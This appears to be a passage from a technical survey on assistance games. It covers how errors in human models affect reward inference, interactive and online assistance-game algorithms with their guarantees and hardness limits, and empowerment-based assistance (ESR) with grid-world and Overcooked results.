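No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two results that point in opposite directions. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a very large error in θ. But they had to construct this case by changing the human's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observes. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ, the expected squared error in θ is at most

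(2/c) × the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strong the curvature is. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in θ. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. The reversed buttons are a large error by this measure, with a divergence of about 1.8, so it isn't surprising that they mislead the robot.

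In experiments that included demonstrations by real people, Hong and colleagues found that small modelling errors didn't cause large reward errors. But they acknowledge that the condition can fail in simple navigation tasks. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. A designer therefore can't assume that small modelling errors will cause only small reward errors without checking that the condition holds.

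### When nobody agrees on policies beforehand

In the cooking case, the human and robot could fail if they had different conventions in mind. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) drops the assumption that they agree on a convention beforehand. Instead, the robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the human sees it before choosing hers. θ stays constant, and the robot never sees the reward.

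For example, the robot might decide which doors in a maze to unlock, and the human then walks to a target that only she knows. Each set of open doors gives her a different maze, so the robot can learn about θ by changing the transitions she faces. The five-room corridor provided extra evidence in the same way, but a robot that controls the doors can choose which mazes she faces. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently when its policies strongly affect the transitions.

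*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets θ change from round to round. In each round, the assistant responds to the human's action and then sees the reward, which a CIRL robot doesn't see. It still needs her signals, because the rewards from earlier rounds don't reveal what she wants in the current one.

Suppose a café customer is in one of six equally common moods each day. She can signal to the waiter only by sitting at the counter or at a table, and the waiter can bring one of three dishes. Soup suits moods 1 to 3, curry suits moods 4 to 6, and stew suits moods 2 to 5. The best arrangement uses one seat for soup and the other for curry, which suits every mood. A planner that picks one dish at a time would start with stew, which suits the most moods, and then add soup or curry, so its two dishes would suit only five of the six moods.

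A planner that picks one option at a time still gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible reward. With k signals, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to that reward, so after k choices at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

This is the 63 percent guarantee mentioned in the Minecraft case. The paper's algorithms achieve it by a different method, which also works when the human's own action affects the reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from 63 percent of the best fixed pair's reward grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If we ignore logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

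The human's algorithm uses the past values of θ to plan both halves of the policy pair, and she follows her half. The assistant doesn't see this plan. It learns separately, for each action she might take, which response has recently earned the most reward. The human rarely changes her plan, which gives the assistant time to adjust.

If the two share a code from the start, the human can use a series of actions to spell out the assistant's new policy whenever her plan changes. The total shortfall then grows only as T^(1/2), which is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. This is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether the players could achieve it without a shared code. In both versions, the human has to run a demanding planning algorithm, so the theorem better describes what two programs could learn to do than what a person would do.

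No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most researchers doubt. The proof uses the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. In the café example, the moods are the elements, the dishes are the sets and the seats are the k choices. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether k sets can cover every element or only slightly more than 63 percent of them. A learning algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish these two cases by playing the corresponding assistance game. This is a worst-case result, so a particular game may be much easier.

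The guarantee also requires that the sequence of θ values doesn't depend on how the players behave. Suppose there are ten possible preferences and nine signals, and an adversary picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds. The assistant earns 1 if it names the right preference. In hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, but the adversary can limit the players to 50 percent, which is less than 63 percent of the fixed code's success rate. People's preferences may change in response to an assistant in less harmful ways than the adversary's choices, but the guarantee doesn't cover those changes either.

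### Helping without inferring a reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the human's influence over what happens next. The method, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ ∣ sₜ)]

where s⁺ is a state some random number of steps in the future. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the human's present action tells an observer about that state. Suppose someone is equally likely to try the left or the right door. If both are locked, she stays where she is either way, and the mutual information is 0. If both are open, her choice determines which room she enters, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The assistant therefore has a reason to unlock the doors, although it doesn't know where she wants to go.

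To estimate this quantity, ESR trains two neural networks to pick the state that actually followed out of a set that also contains states from other moments. Only one network receives the human's action as input. The difference between their scores shows how much her action changed the probability of the state that followed, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

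A theorem also links empowerment to reward. The human's average reward is at least (e/β) times the square root of her empowerment, where β is her reliability under the Boltzmann rule. The theorem requires that every state is reachable, the discount factor is close enough to 1, and her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The bound applies to the average over all these rewards, so it doesn't show that the assistant will help a particular person with a particular goal.

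In a grid world where the assistant could move obstacles out of the human's way, ESR performed about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, with two obstacles. With more obstacles it did better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The other test used Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate people:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
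|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens. In one example, the human put an onion in an empty pot, and the assistant added a second onion to that pot even though another pot was nearly full. But the reward-inference assistant was a weak competitor. It scored about the same as random actions in two kitchens and much lower than them in the third, so the results show that empowerment can be useful, not that it beats a well-trained assistance-game robot such as AssistanceZero.

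ESR avoids the problem of a missing θ, but it still has to observe the human's actions, and nobody tested it with real people. Its objective can also conflict with what someone wants. In the two-door example, opening only one door also gives 1 bit, because her choice still determines whether she goes in or stays outside. The score is the same even if the room she wants is behind the other door. People often pursue goals that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant whose only objective was to keep their options open would have a reason to discourage them.
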